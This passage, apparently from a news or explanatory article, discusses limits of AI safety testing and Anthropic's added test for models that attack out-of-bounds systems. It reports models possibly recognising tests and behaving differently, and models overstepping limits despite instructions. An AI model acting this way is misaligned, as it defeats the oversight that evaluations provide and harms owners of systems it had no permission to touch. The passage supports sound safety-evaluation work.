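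These changes may make tests less informative in some ways. A tightly closed environment is less realistic, so a model may be more likely to recognize it as a test and behave differently. Clear instructions about which systems are off limits would probably have prevented some of the incidents, but a test with such instructions can't show what a model does when its user forgets to give them. AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra also showed that instructions are not a complete safeguard.

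Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. If a model attacks something out of bounds in this exercise, the failure happens before release and in a test environment. Anthropic still says that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release is "challenging".
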